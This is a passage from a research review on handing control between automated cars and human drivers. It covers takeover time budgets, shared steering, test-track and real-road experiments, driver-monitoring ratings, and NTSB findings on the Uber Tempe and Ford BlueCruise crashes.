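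Sleep is easier to define than workload, but it takes much longer to reverse. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator in which drivers could sleep in a reclined seat. When they had to take over, the car raised the backrest, sounded a tone every five seconds, made the tone continuous after 25 seconds and stopped after 30. At 100 km/h, a car covers 833 metres in that time. A sleeping driver therefore cannot take over in time for a lorry that the sensors first recognise at 194 metres, so a Level 3 car has to detect drowsiness well before the driver falls asleep.

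### Fitting the time to the driver

If some drivers need longer than others, the car could give them more time. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) proposed a rule for this, based on an experiment at Delft University of Technology. Fifty-seven people each took over nine times at 100 km/h, always seven seconds before a crash scene, with three levels of traffic and three levels of a memory task. After each takeover, they moved a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked.

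Most drivers wanted more than seven seconds, and those who had taken longer to act wanted the most time. The rule sets the time budget by adding a buffer to the driver's predicted takeover time. The buffer is 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The reader in the lorry example, with an estimated takeover time of 3.25 seconds, would have a budget of 8.55 seconds.

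The rule can, oddly, give a slower driver less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 gets only 8.40. A straight line that Liang and colleagues fitted to the same preferences (0.86 times the takeover time, plus 6.14 seconds) avoids this, and gives the two drivers 8.7 and 8.8 seconds.

The prediction has to come from a separate model. According to Azimi and colleagues, the group's own work on prediction links longer takeover times to drivers' reports of having little spare capacity. A car would need another way to estimate spare capacity, because it is impractical for drivers to fill in a questionnaire while reading.

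The adaptive budgets came a modest 13% closer to the drivers' preferences than a fixed budget of seven seconds. The comparison was tilted in the rule's favor because its two buffers were derived from the same drivers' preferences. Most people also wanted more time, so a fixed budget of nine seconds might have beaten seven as well. Nobody in the experiment experienced an adaptive budget.

Liang and colleagues also conclude that a buffer of five to six seconds gives the best driving. But every driver had seven seconds in total, so a driver with six seconds left had acted after one second. The result may mean that more time improves driving, or that quick drivers and easy situations produce better takeovers.

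When the sensors have only just recognised an obstacle, the car cannot give the driver extra time, and Liang and colleagues accept that it should act at once. It could still adapt its speed beforehand. At 82 km/h, a sensor range of 194 metres gives the driver 8.55 seconds, so the car could drive at that speed whenever its driver is reading. Some warnings are far shorter than any of these time budgets. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests in which two real cars, about to leave their lane, gave average warnings of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds.

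### Handing over the steering

In the simplest transfer, the automation switches off when the driver steers or brakes. The alternative is shared control, in which a motor in the steering column keeps applying a gentle force while the driver steers.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with 24 drivers wearing virtual-reality headsets. The car overtook slower traffic on a country road at 50 km/h, and on every automated trip it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The more the driver's steering force conflicted with the car's, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Drivers disliked resistance but welcomed subtle guidance in the direction they already meant to go.

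The experiment used partial automation without a takeover request, and George and colleagues regard the results as preliminary. Still, the results suggest that the lorry's automation should release the wheel immediately when the driver swerves out of the lane, because lane-keeping would resist the swerve. On a gentle bend with nothing ahead, fading the assistance out over several seconds is more sensible, because Merat and colleagues found that steering was unsteady for 35 to 40 seconds after a handover.

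Designers must also decide how hard a driver has to steer or brake to take control. The published designs differ widely.

| Design | Steering needed | Brake pedal needed |
|---|---|---|
| George and colleagues | 0.2 N m of torque | No pedals in use |
| *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* | 2.0 N m of torque | 5% |
| Petermeijer | About 0.5 m from the lane centre | 25% |
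| Eriksson and colleagues | About 1 m/s sideways | 25% |

On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, 0.2 N m is roughly the pull of a 100-gram weight hung from the rim, and 2.0 N m is roughly the pull of a 1-kilogram weight. A knee or a dropped book could easily exceed the lower threshold, and an adult who means to steer can still easily reach the higher one. These thresholds are design choices, since none of these experiments compared different ones.

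An accidental takeover is dangerous because the driver may not notice it, and then nobody is driving. A car can guard against this by requiring both torque on the steering wheel and a hand detected by sensors in the rim. It should also signal every change of control with a distinct sound.

The opposite confusion is also possible. In the switching mode that George and colleagues tested, the automation began to resume control once the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for a second. A driver in full control may apply almost no torque on a straight road, so the car could start steering again without the driver wanting it to. Requiring a button press to reactivate the automation would prevent this.

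### Should the car keep braking?

*Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* sets out a test for whether a takeover is feasible. The available time is

(distance to the hazard − safe distance) / speed

and it has to exceed the time the driver needs to react, take the controls and steady the car. If it does not, the car strengthens the warning and acts itself, for example by braking. For the lorry, this gives the same 5.3 seconds as before. If steadying the car takes the full 35 to 40 seconds, no urgent takeover would ever pass, and the car would always have to help.

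Even gentle braking by the car would help. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² from the moment of the request, it stops in 193 metres, just short of the lorry, even if the driver never responds. The film-watching driver who needed six seconds would take over at 57 km/h with 64 metres left, and a hard stop from that speed takes 16 metres.

The drawbacks mainly affect other people. Traffic behind may not expect the car to slow, and a driver who changes lane after three seconds does so at 78 km/h, which is awkward if the next lane is moving at 120 km/h. A false alarm would also slow the car unnecessarily. These drawbacks seem acceptable to avoid a collision at motorway speed, but the experiments above did not test how drivers respond to a car that is already braking when they look up.

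If touching the pedal during a takeover cancels the car's own braking, a driver who presses lightly will slow the car less. The car should keep braking until the driver brakes harder than it does or has steered clear of the hazard.

### Training

Ordinary driving lessons do not teach people to take over from a machine, but practice helps. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster the second time, and Eriksson and colleagues found that needless braking became less frequent as drivers gained experience. A carmaker could therefore have new owners practise a takeover before first use. But these gains appeared within a single session and may fade before an owner's first urgent request. Training should also include a failure without any request, so that people do not learn to wait for the tone.

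### A specification for the blocked lane

This specification is for a Level 3 car travelling at 100 km/h on a dry motorway, with sensors that recognise a stationary lorry at 194 metres. "Strong" means several experiments agree, "moderate" means one or two small experiments support the choice, and "judgement" means the choice rests on arithmetic or engineering sense.

| Design choice | Specification | Evidence |
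|---|---|---|
| Non-driving tasks | Nothing in the hands; films only on a fixed screen that pauses at the request | Strong for empty hands, judgement for the pause |
| Early warning | "Attention please" five seconds before the request, if a traffic report reveals the lorry in time | Moderate |
| Signal | Sound and seat vibration together, with a visual message | Strong against light alone, moderate for the exact mix |
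| Content | Show whether the next lane is free; do not highlight the lorry | Moderate, and untested when the display is wrong |
| Readiness | Camera checks for drowsiness and full hands; eyes on the road do not count as proof of readiness | Judgement |
| Timing | Request as soon as the sensors recognise the lorry; drive at 82 km/h if the driver is likely to need 8.55 seconds | Judgement |
| Braking | 2 m/s² from the moment of the request, until the driver brakes harder or steers clear | Judgement |
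| Steering override | 2 N m with a hand on the wheel, then immediate release | Judgement |
| Who is driving | Distinct icon and sound at each change; automation returns only at the press of a button | Judgement |
| Training | Practice before first use, including one failure without a request | Moderate for practice, judgement for the rest |

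## Drivers on test tracks and public roads

The specification for the blocked lane assumes that the car has recognised the lorry. If a Level 2 car fails to recognise it, it sounds no tone, and avoiding a crash depends on the driver, who may have been watching the car drive well for half an hour. Researchers can stage this failure on a closed track with a real car and an obstacle soft enough to hit.

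### Lost vigilance and overtrust

A driver who supervises a car has to watch for something that rarely happens. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes how badly people do this, even for short periods. Some pick up a phone, and others keep facing the road while their minds wander. Psychologists call this lapse in attention a loss of vigilance, and it was central to Bainbridge's argument.

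Overtrust is a different problem, in which the driver sees the lorry but relies on the car to respond because it has braked for every other vehicle that day. Each uneventful trip gives the driver more reason to rely on the car. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness* lists wrong ideas about what a system can do among the common problems with Level 2 cars, along with mode confusion, in which drivers lose track of which mode the car is in.

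A reminder to watch the road may restore vigilance. It is less obvious how it would help an overtrusting driver, who is already watching.

### Crashing with eyes on the road

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments by researchers at Volvo Cars. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes and then met an obstacle the system did not handle. The system was actually a person driving from the back seat, an arrangement researchers call a Wizard-of-Oz test.

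In the experiment reported in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), the test car followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. The driver could first see the obstacle, either a car-shaped balloon or a rubbish bag, from a crest in the road 11 seconds away from it. The car ahead then hid the obstacle, and pulled aside when the test car was about three seconds (60 metres) from it. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. A hard stop from 70 km/h takes 24 metres, so even a driver who had missed the first glimpse had about 1.9 seconds to start braking after the car ahead pulled aside.

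The researchers had told the drivers to supervise the car as if they were driving, and had warned them that it might not handle objects in the lane. Sixty of the 76 drivers had learned this in a classroom. Drivers who looked away too long or too often got reminders, which kept their eyes on the road.

Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. With this many drivers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. All but one of the 76 were looking at the road throughout the last two seconds. None of the 21 braked, about half never began to steer, and a third never put their hands on the wheel. Most drivers had noticed something much earlier. In the larger experiment, the typical driver showed surprise, for example by craning forward, about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, but did not steer until about 1.5 seconds before it.

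Some drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, with further reminders if they let go.

| Obstacle | Crashes with the hands-on rule | Crashes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon car | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Rubbish bag | 4 of 15 | 9 of 31 |
| Both | 9 of 30 (30%) | 12 of 46 (26%) |

The rule did not make drivers steer earlier either. The groups were small, so the rule could still have prevented or caused some crashes, but these figures are no reason to rely on it to help drivers avoid an obstacle ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues think it might help more if a car suddenly steered the wrong way, because a driver already holding the wheel could resist by reflex.

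Trust was much more closely related to crashing. Afterwards, drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did. Of those who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay by how people judge an approaching object. Its image grows as it gets closer, and someone driving by hand brakes when it grows faster than expected. A driver who expects the car to brake waits longer to act, because a working car would also get fairly close before slowing. The Level 2 driver approaching the lorry had the same difficulty. Their account does not explain why 25 of the high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. Those drivers seem to have shown surprise earlier than the ones who crashed, but the difference was not statistically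 clear.

The 28% warrants caution because the drivers were Volvo employees on an otherwise empty track, and some may have assumed that the person behind them would step in. They also rated their trust after they knew the outcome, and someone who has just hit a balloon car has a motive to say that the car should have stopped. A staged surprise like this can show that attentive, well-instructed people sometimes fail to act, but not how often this happens on the road, where such obstacles are much rarer and hitting one could be fatal.

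The result is still evidence against relying on attention reminders, because a camera can check where the driver is looking and a sensor can check for hands on the wheel, but neither can detect what the driver expects the car to do. Monitoring over a longer period may be more useful. In an earlier analysis cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half-hour, and slow responses to reminders were another sign of risk. A car could respond to these signs by handing back some of the work, such as the steering, instead of repeating the same message. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the car needs an active one.

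### The same obstacle after a takeover request

Pipkorn's (2022) doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, describes a later experiment with the same kind of obstacle. This time the drivers did not have to supervise the car, and they received a request to take over either 18 or 9 seconds before the obstacle. Nobody crashed. Drivers who got the earlier request often began braking before the car ahead had moved aside.

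A comparison group drove with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but leaves the steering to the driver. These drivers got no takeover request and none of them crashed either, so the lack of a request does not by itself explain the crashes in the first experiments. After steering for half an hour, they knew they had to avoid the obstacle themselves. The groups come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a nearly perfect Level 2 system is harder to supervise than a more limited one.

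Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, tested an easier hazard, a narrow path between traffic cones. Seventeen drivers played a game on a tablet for 4.5 or 14 minutes, and the request to take over came 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone. All got through without crashing. They started steering at about the same time as when driving by hand, or earlier, and their speeds and accelerations were slightly higher. The hazard was no surprise, because they had driven through the cones twice before the automation was first switched on.

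These results look much better than those from simulators, where drivers returning from a tablet handled the car roughly. One explanation is that drivers steer more gently when they can feel the forces of a real car. Pipkorn thinks timing is the more likely explanation. The simulator experiments usually sounded the tone when the hazard appeared, so drivers had to put down the tablet and find the controls as it approached. On the track, they had at least five seconds to do this beforehand. Neither experiment can separate the two explanations, because both the setting and the timing had changed.

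The track results therefore do not show that a seven-second warning is enough in the case of the lorry. To give even the shorter warning of nine seconds at 100 km/h, the car would have to recognise the lorry from 250 metres away, but its sensors reach only 194 metres.

### Calm handovers in traffic

*Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) reports that only three of the 129 takeover studies that Zhang and colleagues combined took place on roads, and only two on test tracks. The shortage is understandable because researchers cannot ethically surprise a driver with a blocked lane in live traffic. Road experiments therefore measure handovers in which nothing is wrong.

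Jarosch, Gold and colleagues review results from both settings in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*. Their road figures come from an experiment by Marberger and colleagues with a Wizard-of-Oz car. The first two simulator rows show Eriksson and Stanton's medians, and the other times are means.

| Setting | Before the request | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Road, not urgent | Searching in a bag on the back seat | 5.1 s |
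| Road, not urgent | Reading a printed magazine | 5.0 s |
| Road, not urgent | Playing Tetris on a fixed screen | 3.5 s |
| Simulator, not urgent | Reading a printed magazine | 6.1 s |
| Simulator, not urgent | Watching the system | 4.6 s |
| Simulator, lane change needed | Reading on a handheld tablet | 2.8 s |
| Simulator, lane change needed | Reading on a mounted tablet | 2.25 s |

The magazine readers took 1.5 seconds longer than the comparison group both on the road and in the simulator, although the two comparison groups were doing different things. *Noncritical State Transitions During Conditionally Automated Driving on German Freeways* (2019) also reports delays, among 34 people in a Wizard-of-Oz car near Stuttgart. They took longer to resume driving if they had been holding something or had turned away from the road, and the car then wandered more in its lane. The drivers mostly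 rated the handovers as harmless. The simulator finding that full hands slow people down thus seems to hold on real roads. The times are harder to compare, because Eriksson and Stanton's include a button press.

Urgency affects takeover times more than the move from simulator to road does. Nobody has a road measurement of an urgent takeover to compare with the 5.3 seconds in the lorry example, and using a time of 5.0 seconds from a calm handover instead would be misleading.

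Where drivers look after a take-over request may matter more than how fast they respond. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024) studied 30 Volvo employees driving on a ring road in Gothenburg with speed limits of 70 and 80 km/h. The drivers could bring a phone or a magazine, and each got four requests. They looked at the road about 75% of the time when driving manually, but only 41% with the automation on. One driver looked away for about five minutes during automated driving.

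When the takeover request came, 37% of drivers were looking at the road, and one second later only 8% were. The tone had drawn their eyes to the instrument cluster, which showed a message that the automation was ending and a red bar counting down six seconds. To take over, they had to hold down two buttons on the wheel for 0.6 seconds while the same display showed their progress. Their attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to normal, in which time a car at 80 km/h travels 333 metres.

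*Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023) reports that all 30 drivers on the same drives took over within ten seconds. By the measure most simulator studies use, every handover was a success. But according to Pipkorn's thesis, about 5% of the drivers switched the automation off without having looked ahead at all. Also, even with no failures among 30 drivers, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

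Much of this is a fault in the display that designers can correct. They could put the message close to the driver's view of the road, keep it short and, as Pipkorn suggests, have the car keep control until a camera detects that the driver has looked ahead. That check suits a planned motorway exit, but in front of the lorry it would be dangerous if the car kept control because its camera had missed a glance.

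### L3Pilot and Hi-Drive

The largest European trial of Level 3 driving was L3Pilot, which Volkswagen coordinated. It had 34 partners, including 13 carmakers, and a budget of €68 million, according to *Methodological challenges related to real-world automated driving pilots* (2019). About 750 people took part in drives totalling more than 400,000 kilometres on motorways and in cities, according to *Piloting Automated Driving on European Roads*, from the European Commission's CORDIS service.

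The project estimated that Level 3 cars could reduce injury crashes, and drivers' expectations and experiences were both positive. But it called its results "still somewhat inconclusive" because the systems were not yet mature. Because the systems were prototypes and safety concerns limited what the project could try on open roads, eight separate studies with about 600 people examined drivers' behaviour in more detail. The test distance of 400,000 kilometres is also short for a safety claim. By the 3/r rule, driving that far without a failed handover would show only that such failures are rarer than one in about 133,000 kilometres.

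The successor project, Hi-Drive, had the same difficulty. Hi-Drive's *Final project results* describe trials on European motorways, in cities and in Finnish Lapland, with many of the tests in closed areas for safety. RWTH Aachen gives a total of 20,000 participants, but this counts people from surveys, simulator studies and road studies together. Both projects are better evidence of how the technology performs and how much people like it than of what happens when a driver is slow to take over.

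### What drivers do over weeks

In an experiment, the researcher decides when the automation is on, whereas owners decide for themselves and may choose easy roads or moments when they want to use their phones. Recording owners' everyday driving captures those choices but makes it harder to tell what the automation caused.

*Visual attention and steering wheel control* used recordings of 16 Tesla owners on motorways. Immediately after they switched on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, the share of hands-free driving rose by 32% and they looked down more often. Vigilance would take time to fade, so an immediate change looks more like a decision to relax. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* used 290 recorded cases of drivers switching Autopilot off to build a statistical model of where they look. Engineers could use it to simulate a driver taking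 back control, but only in calm handovers that the driver chose.

The driver has no such choice when the system itself switches off. *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving* examined this in the recorded driving of 14 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The drivers' glances at the road became shorter, and their eyes moved repeatedly between the road and the instrument cluster. In the journal version, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) interpret this as a search for information about what the automation was doing. The same pattern appeared in Gothenburg. Seeing it again in cars that people were using on their own trips makes it less likely that the Swedish result was peculiar to one display.

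IIHS and MIT lent cars to volunteers for a month at a time. In an early analysis of Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers who had got used to it were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. Taking both hands off was still rare. In a later and larger study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), drivers did so for less than 1% of their motorway time, counting all modes of driving.

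Distraction was much more common. The 29 drivers in that study ate, groomed themselves and handled electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Because the software was updated during the project, the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by version. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group had the newest software, which gave more insistent warnings to keep their hands on the wheel, and was distracted more than 30% of the time with Pilot Assist throughout the month.

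The study can't show whether the stronger warnings backfired, because the third group also drove more on motorways and its training stressed the system's benefits, while the earlier training had stressed its limits. With only nine or ten people in each group, the effects of these differences can't be separated. The drives took place between 2016 and 2019. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) appeared in a journal six years after the last of them, by which time carmakers had moved on to newer designs.

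In the companion study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, because the car sensed only turning force. Tesla users quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* also complain about getting warnings with their hands on the wheel.

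Drivers usually responded to warnings within three seconds by nudging the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first warnings rose by 26%, but the rate of warnings that escalated fell by 64%, because drivers had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. Camera footage showed that they had become less attentive. Around the warnings, they looked away more, did other things more often and more often had both hands off the wheel. A manufacturer that tracked only escalated warnings would have wrongly concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

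The warnings changed behaviour, as Alexandra Mueller of IIHS points out, which is a reason to keep them. Drivers learned from them to do what the sensor measured. A camera that tracks gaze would be harder to satisfy with a nudge of the steering wheel, but the Volvo track experiments show that drivers can watch the road and still fail to act.

All these volunteers knew that cameras were recording them, so unobserved owners may behave worse. In a report for state television, *太危险，男子高速打开“智驾”后睡着了！*, 李 and 曹 (2026) describe a driver in China who stayed asleep for about three minutes, despite repeated hooting, while using assisted driving on a motorway. Another motorist filmed him in October 2026.

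### Whether partial automation reduces crashes

More distraction doesn't necessarily lead to more crashes, because adaptive cruise control keeps longer gaps than many drivers do, which could offset some of the inattention. Insurance and police records cover far more driving than any experiment, so they are better suited to measuring the net effect on crashes.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims alongside IIHS, saw early evidence that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes. In later work, Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, but adaptive cruise control and ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction (CleanTechnica, 2024).

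Claims data do not record the type of road, Automotive Dive explains, so crashes on residential streets, where few people would have partial automation on, could hide any benefit on motorways. IIHS therefore added police reports to separate crashes by road type. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist crashed less on motorways than those with only emergency braking or lane-departure prevention. But they also crashed less on roads with limits of 35 mph or below, where the system could hardly have been responsible. More likely, the buyers or the cars differed in some other way. For BMWs, partial automation brought no significant reduction in crashes beyond that of lane-departure prevention alone.

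In a statement by IIHS (2024), its president, David Harkey, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats." That goes a little further than the data. The studies compared cars with and without the equipment but could not determine whether it was on at the time of a crash, so they could have missed a small benefit or a small harm. They also covered BMWs from 2013 to 2017 and Nissans from 2017 to 2019, and provide little evidence about newer hands-free systems. They do show that the benefits of emergency braking cannot be used as evidence that the automation sold with it improves safety.

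### What owners think their cars can do

The drivers who crashed on Volvo's track believed something false about the car half an hour after being told the truth. Owners, who may never have read the manual, often hold similar beliefs. In an IIHS survey reported by Automotive Fleet, 53% of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

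IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* suggests that product names contribute, since "Assist" implies help for a driver and "Autopilot" does not. The order of the percentages is consistent with this, but Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, which is a stronger hint than any name that the car can drive itself. Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist are a fairer comparison because both required hands on the wheel, although Tesla owners were younger and mostly men. To isolate the effect of the name, researchers would have to describe the same system to different people under different names.

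Ford's BlueCruise and ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while Super Cruise and Autopilot stop steering, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. In another IIHS survey, of 1,260 owners, those whose systems stayed on were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would take their hands off the wheel in stressful situations, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*.

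This would fit the track result for drivers who steered for themselves, and it supports the case for the shared control that some drivers disliked in the virtual-reality experiment. However, the owners answered questions about imagined situations, and people who want to stay involved may choose cars that let them. A survey can cheaply check a thousand people for a dangerous belief, but whether people say they are comfortable treating a car as self-driving may not match whether they watch the road.

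### The IIHS safeguard ratings

Drivers adapt to whatever a car lets them do, so IIHS began to rate what cars allow. To test driver monitoring, its engineers cover the camera lens, hide the driver's face, and have the driver look down and let go of the wheel. In hands-free cars, they also have the driver hold a foam block about the size of a phone. In each case, the system should refuse to switch on, or give an alert if it is already on. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, none of the first 14 systems met all these requirements, although Ford's two came very close.

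These tests are quick, repeatable and the same for every manufacturer, so they are useful to buyers and give carmakers a clear target. They would expose a car that accepts a nudge of the wheel as proof of attention. However, they test the car, with an engineer playing the inattentive driver, and a good result does not establish that owners will pay attention or crash less. They also could not have identified the Volvo drivers who held the wheel and watched the obstacle until they hit it. Finding such drivers requires a test in which the car does nothing and a person has to act, and IIHS would have to test many people for each model.

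## What crash investigations found

Researchers could not use a real pedestrian, or an occupied car stopped on a motorway, to test whether a driver takes back control in time. Some crashes happen in those situations, and investigators can then use the car's records to work out what the software detected, when it warned the driver and what the driver did. The most detailed accounts come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them.

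### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and a test operator was in the driver's seat. The times below come from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Time before impact | What happened |
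|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 s | An alarm sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 s | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 s | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

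The radar detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. The car was more than 100 metres away, travelling at about 43 mph, and a hard stop from that speed takes 23 metres. But the software could not predict her path. It needed to compare her position with her earlier positions, and *Blind Spot* explains that each new classification reset the tracking. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 6 metres in the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the recognition of an emergency, but the software repeatedly discarded its record of that movement.

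The fault was in the specification. Streetsblog USA (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Because Herzberg was not at a crosswalk, the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross.

Uber deliberately delayed braking to avoid stopping hard for false alarms. After detecting an emergency, the system waited one second to check the hazard and give the operator a chance to act. It would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision; otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began and less than 4 metres away when it ended. Braking hard at the start of the delay would have prevented the collision or made it a slow one. Fortune (2018) reports that Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking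 while its system was driving, to reduce "the potential for erratic behavior".

The operator was the fallback, so this design was safe only if the operator was watching the road. According to Fortune (2019), the operator was watching a video on a phone. The alarm could not make up for that, because 0.2 seconds of warning is far shorter than any average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found.

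NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, leaving one person to do a monitoring job that people do badly.

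After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and revised its software. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing such cars on public roads.

### Glances that reset the timer

Uber's operator was a paid employee in a prototype. Six years later, two privately owned 2022 Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at night in separate crashes. Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system for hands-free driving on mapped motorways. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs the crashes using data from several recorders in each car.

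| Time before impact | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 26 s | Alert to look at the road (29 s) | Alert to look at the road (26 s) |
| 12 s | Stationary Honda comes into the line of sight | |
| 8 s | Second alert to look at the road | |
| 5 s | Driver is glancing between the screen and the road | Stationary Hyundai comes into the line of sight, unless traffic hides it |
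| 2 s | | Sensors track a car that has just swerved around the Hyundai |
| 0.4 s | | Sensors detect the Hyundai, with the lowest level of confidence |
| 0.2 s | Driver's last glance at the road | Software requests a collision warning in these last 0.2 s |
| 0 s | Impact at 74.7 mph | Impact at 72.4 mph |

Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered. The San Antonio crash killed the Honda's driver. The Philadelphia crash killed the driver of a broken-down Toyota and the Hyundai's driver, who had stopped to help.

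The San Antonio driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The road was straight and lit, and a hard stop from 74.7 mph has to begin 2.1 seconds before impact, so an attentive driver would have had almost ten seconds to notice the Honda and brake.

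The car's monitor nevertheless recorded him as attentive throughout those five seconds. It tracked the driver's gaze with a camera on the steering column and gave an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away. Any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could therefore alternate between looking away for 4.8 seconds and glancing at the road for 0.2 seconds, spending 96% of the trip looking away without ever getting an alert. At 74.7 mph, the car would travel 160 metres each time the driver looked away.

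A glance that short is rarely enough to recognise a stopped car. The NTSB cites a laboratory experiment in which people watched brief clips of driving scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed 57% of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious. A driver on a quiet motorway expects stopped cars to be even rarer than the hazards in those clips.

The NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The period was closer to 35 seconds, because the first alert came 29 seconds before impact and followed at least five seconds of looking away. He looked away for around half of it. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, already had a stricter rule. To earn its top ratings, a monitor has to respond when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The driver's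 glances of 0.4 seconds or less would not have reset it. Another warning might not have helped, though, because he had already received two.

### A phone that passed as the road

In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the driver's eyes as on the road throughout the last five seconds before the crash. But a photograph it took two seconds before the crash shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

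NTSB investigators tested the monitor by putting another driver in the same position in a similar car. When he looked at a phone resting on top of the wheel, the monitor classified him as looking at the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera pointed at the driver's face, so it could measure the direction of his gaze but not detect what was in the way.

In both crashes, the monitor worked as Ford had specified. The specification counted a 0.2-second glance as looking back at the road and looking towards the windscreen as paying attention, and both assumptions were false. IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* had rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other Level 2 systems. A monitor can therefore be better than most and still fail to detect a driver using a phone.

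### What Ford's cars left to the driver

BlueCruise's cruise control slows for traffic ahead, but Ford designed it so that above 65 mph it does not slow for a vehicle its sensors have never detected moving. Hands-free driving was available up to 80 mph. At the speeds of both crashes, only the driver and the separate emergency braking system could respond to a parked car. The braking system would act only at its highest confidence level. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind, which combine radar and a camera, to reach that level at high speed and at night.

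Ford says that sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stationary vehicles, particularly at long range, and that braking for them would endanger the traffic behind. It considers its approach consistent with the rest of the industry. The concern about false alarms is reasonable, but the design makes the driver's attention essential at the speeds where a mistake is most dangerous. The owner's manual included general warnings about cruise control but did not mention the 65 mph limit.

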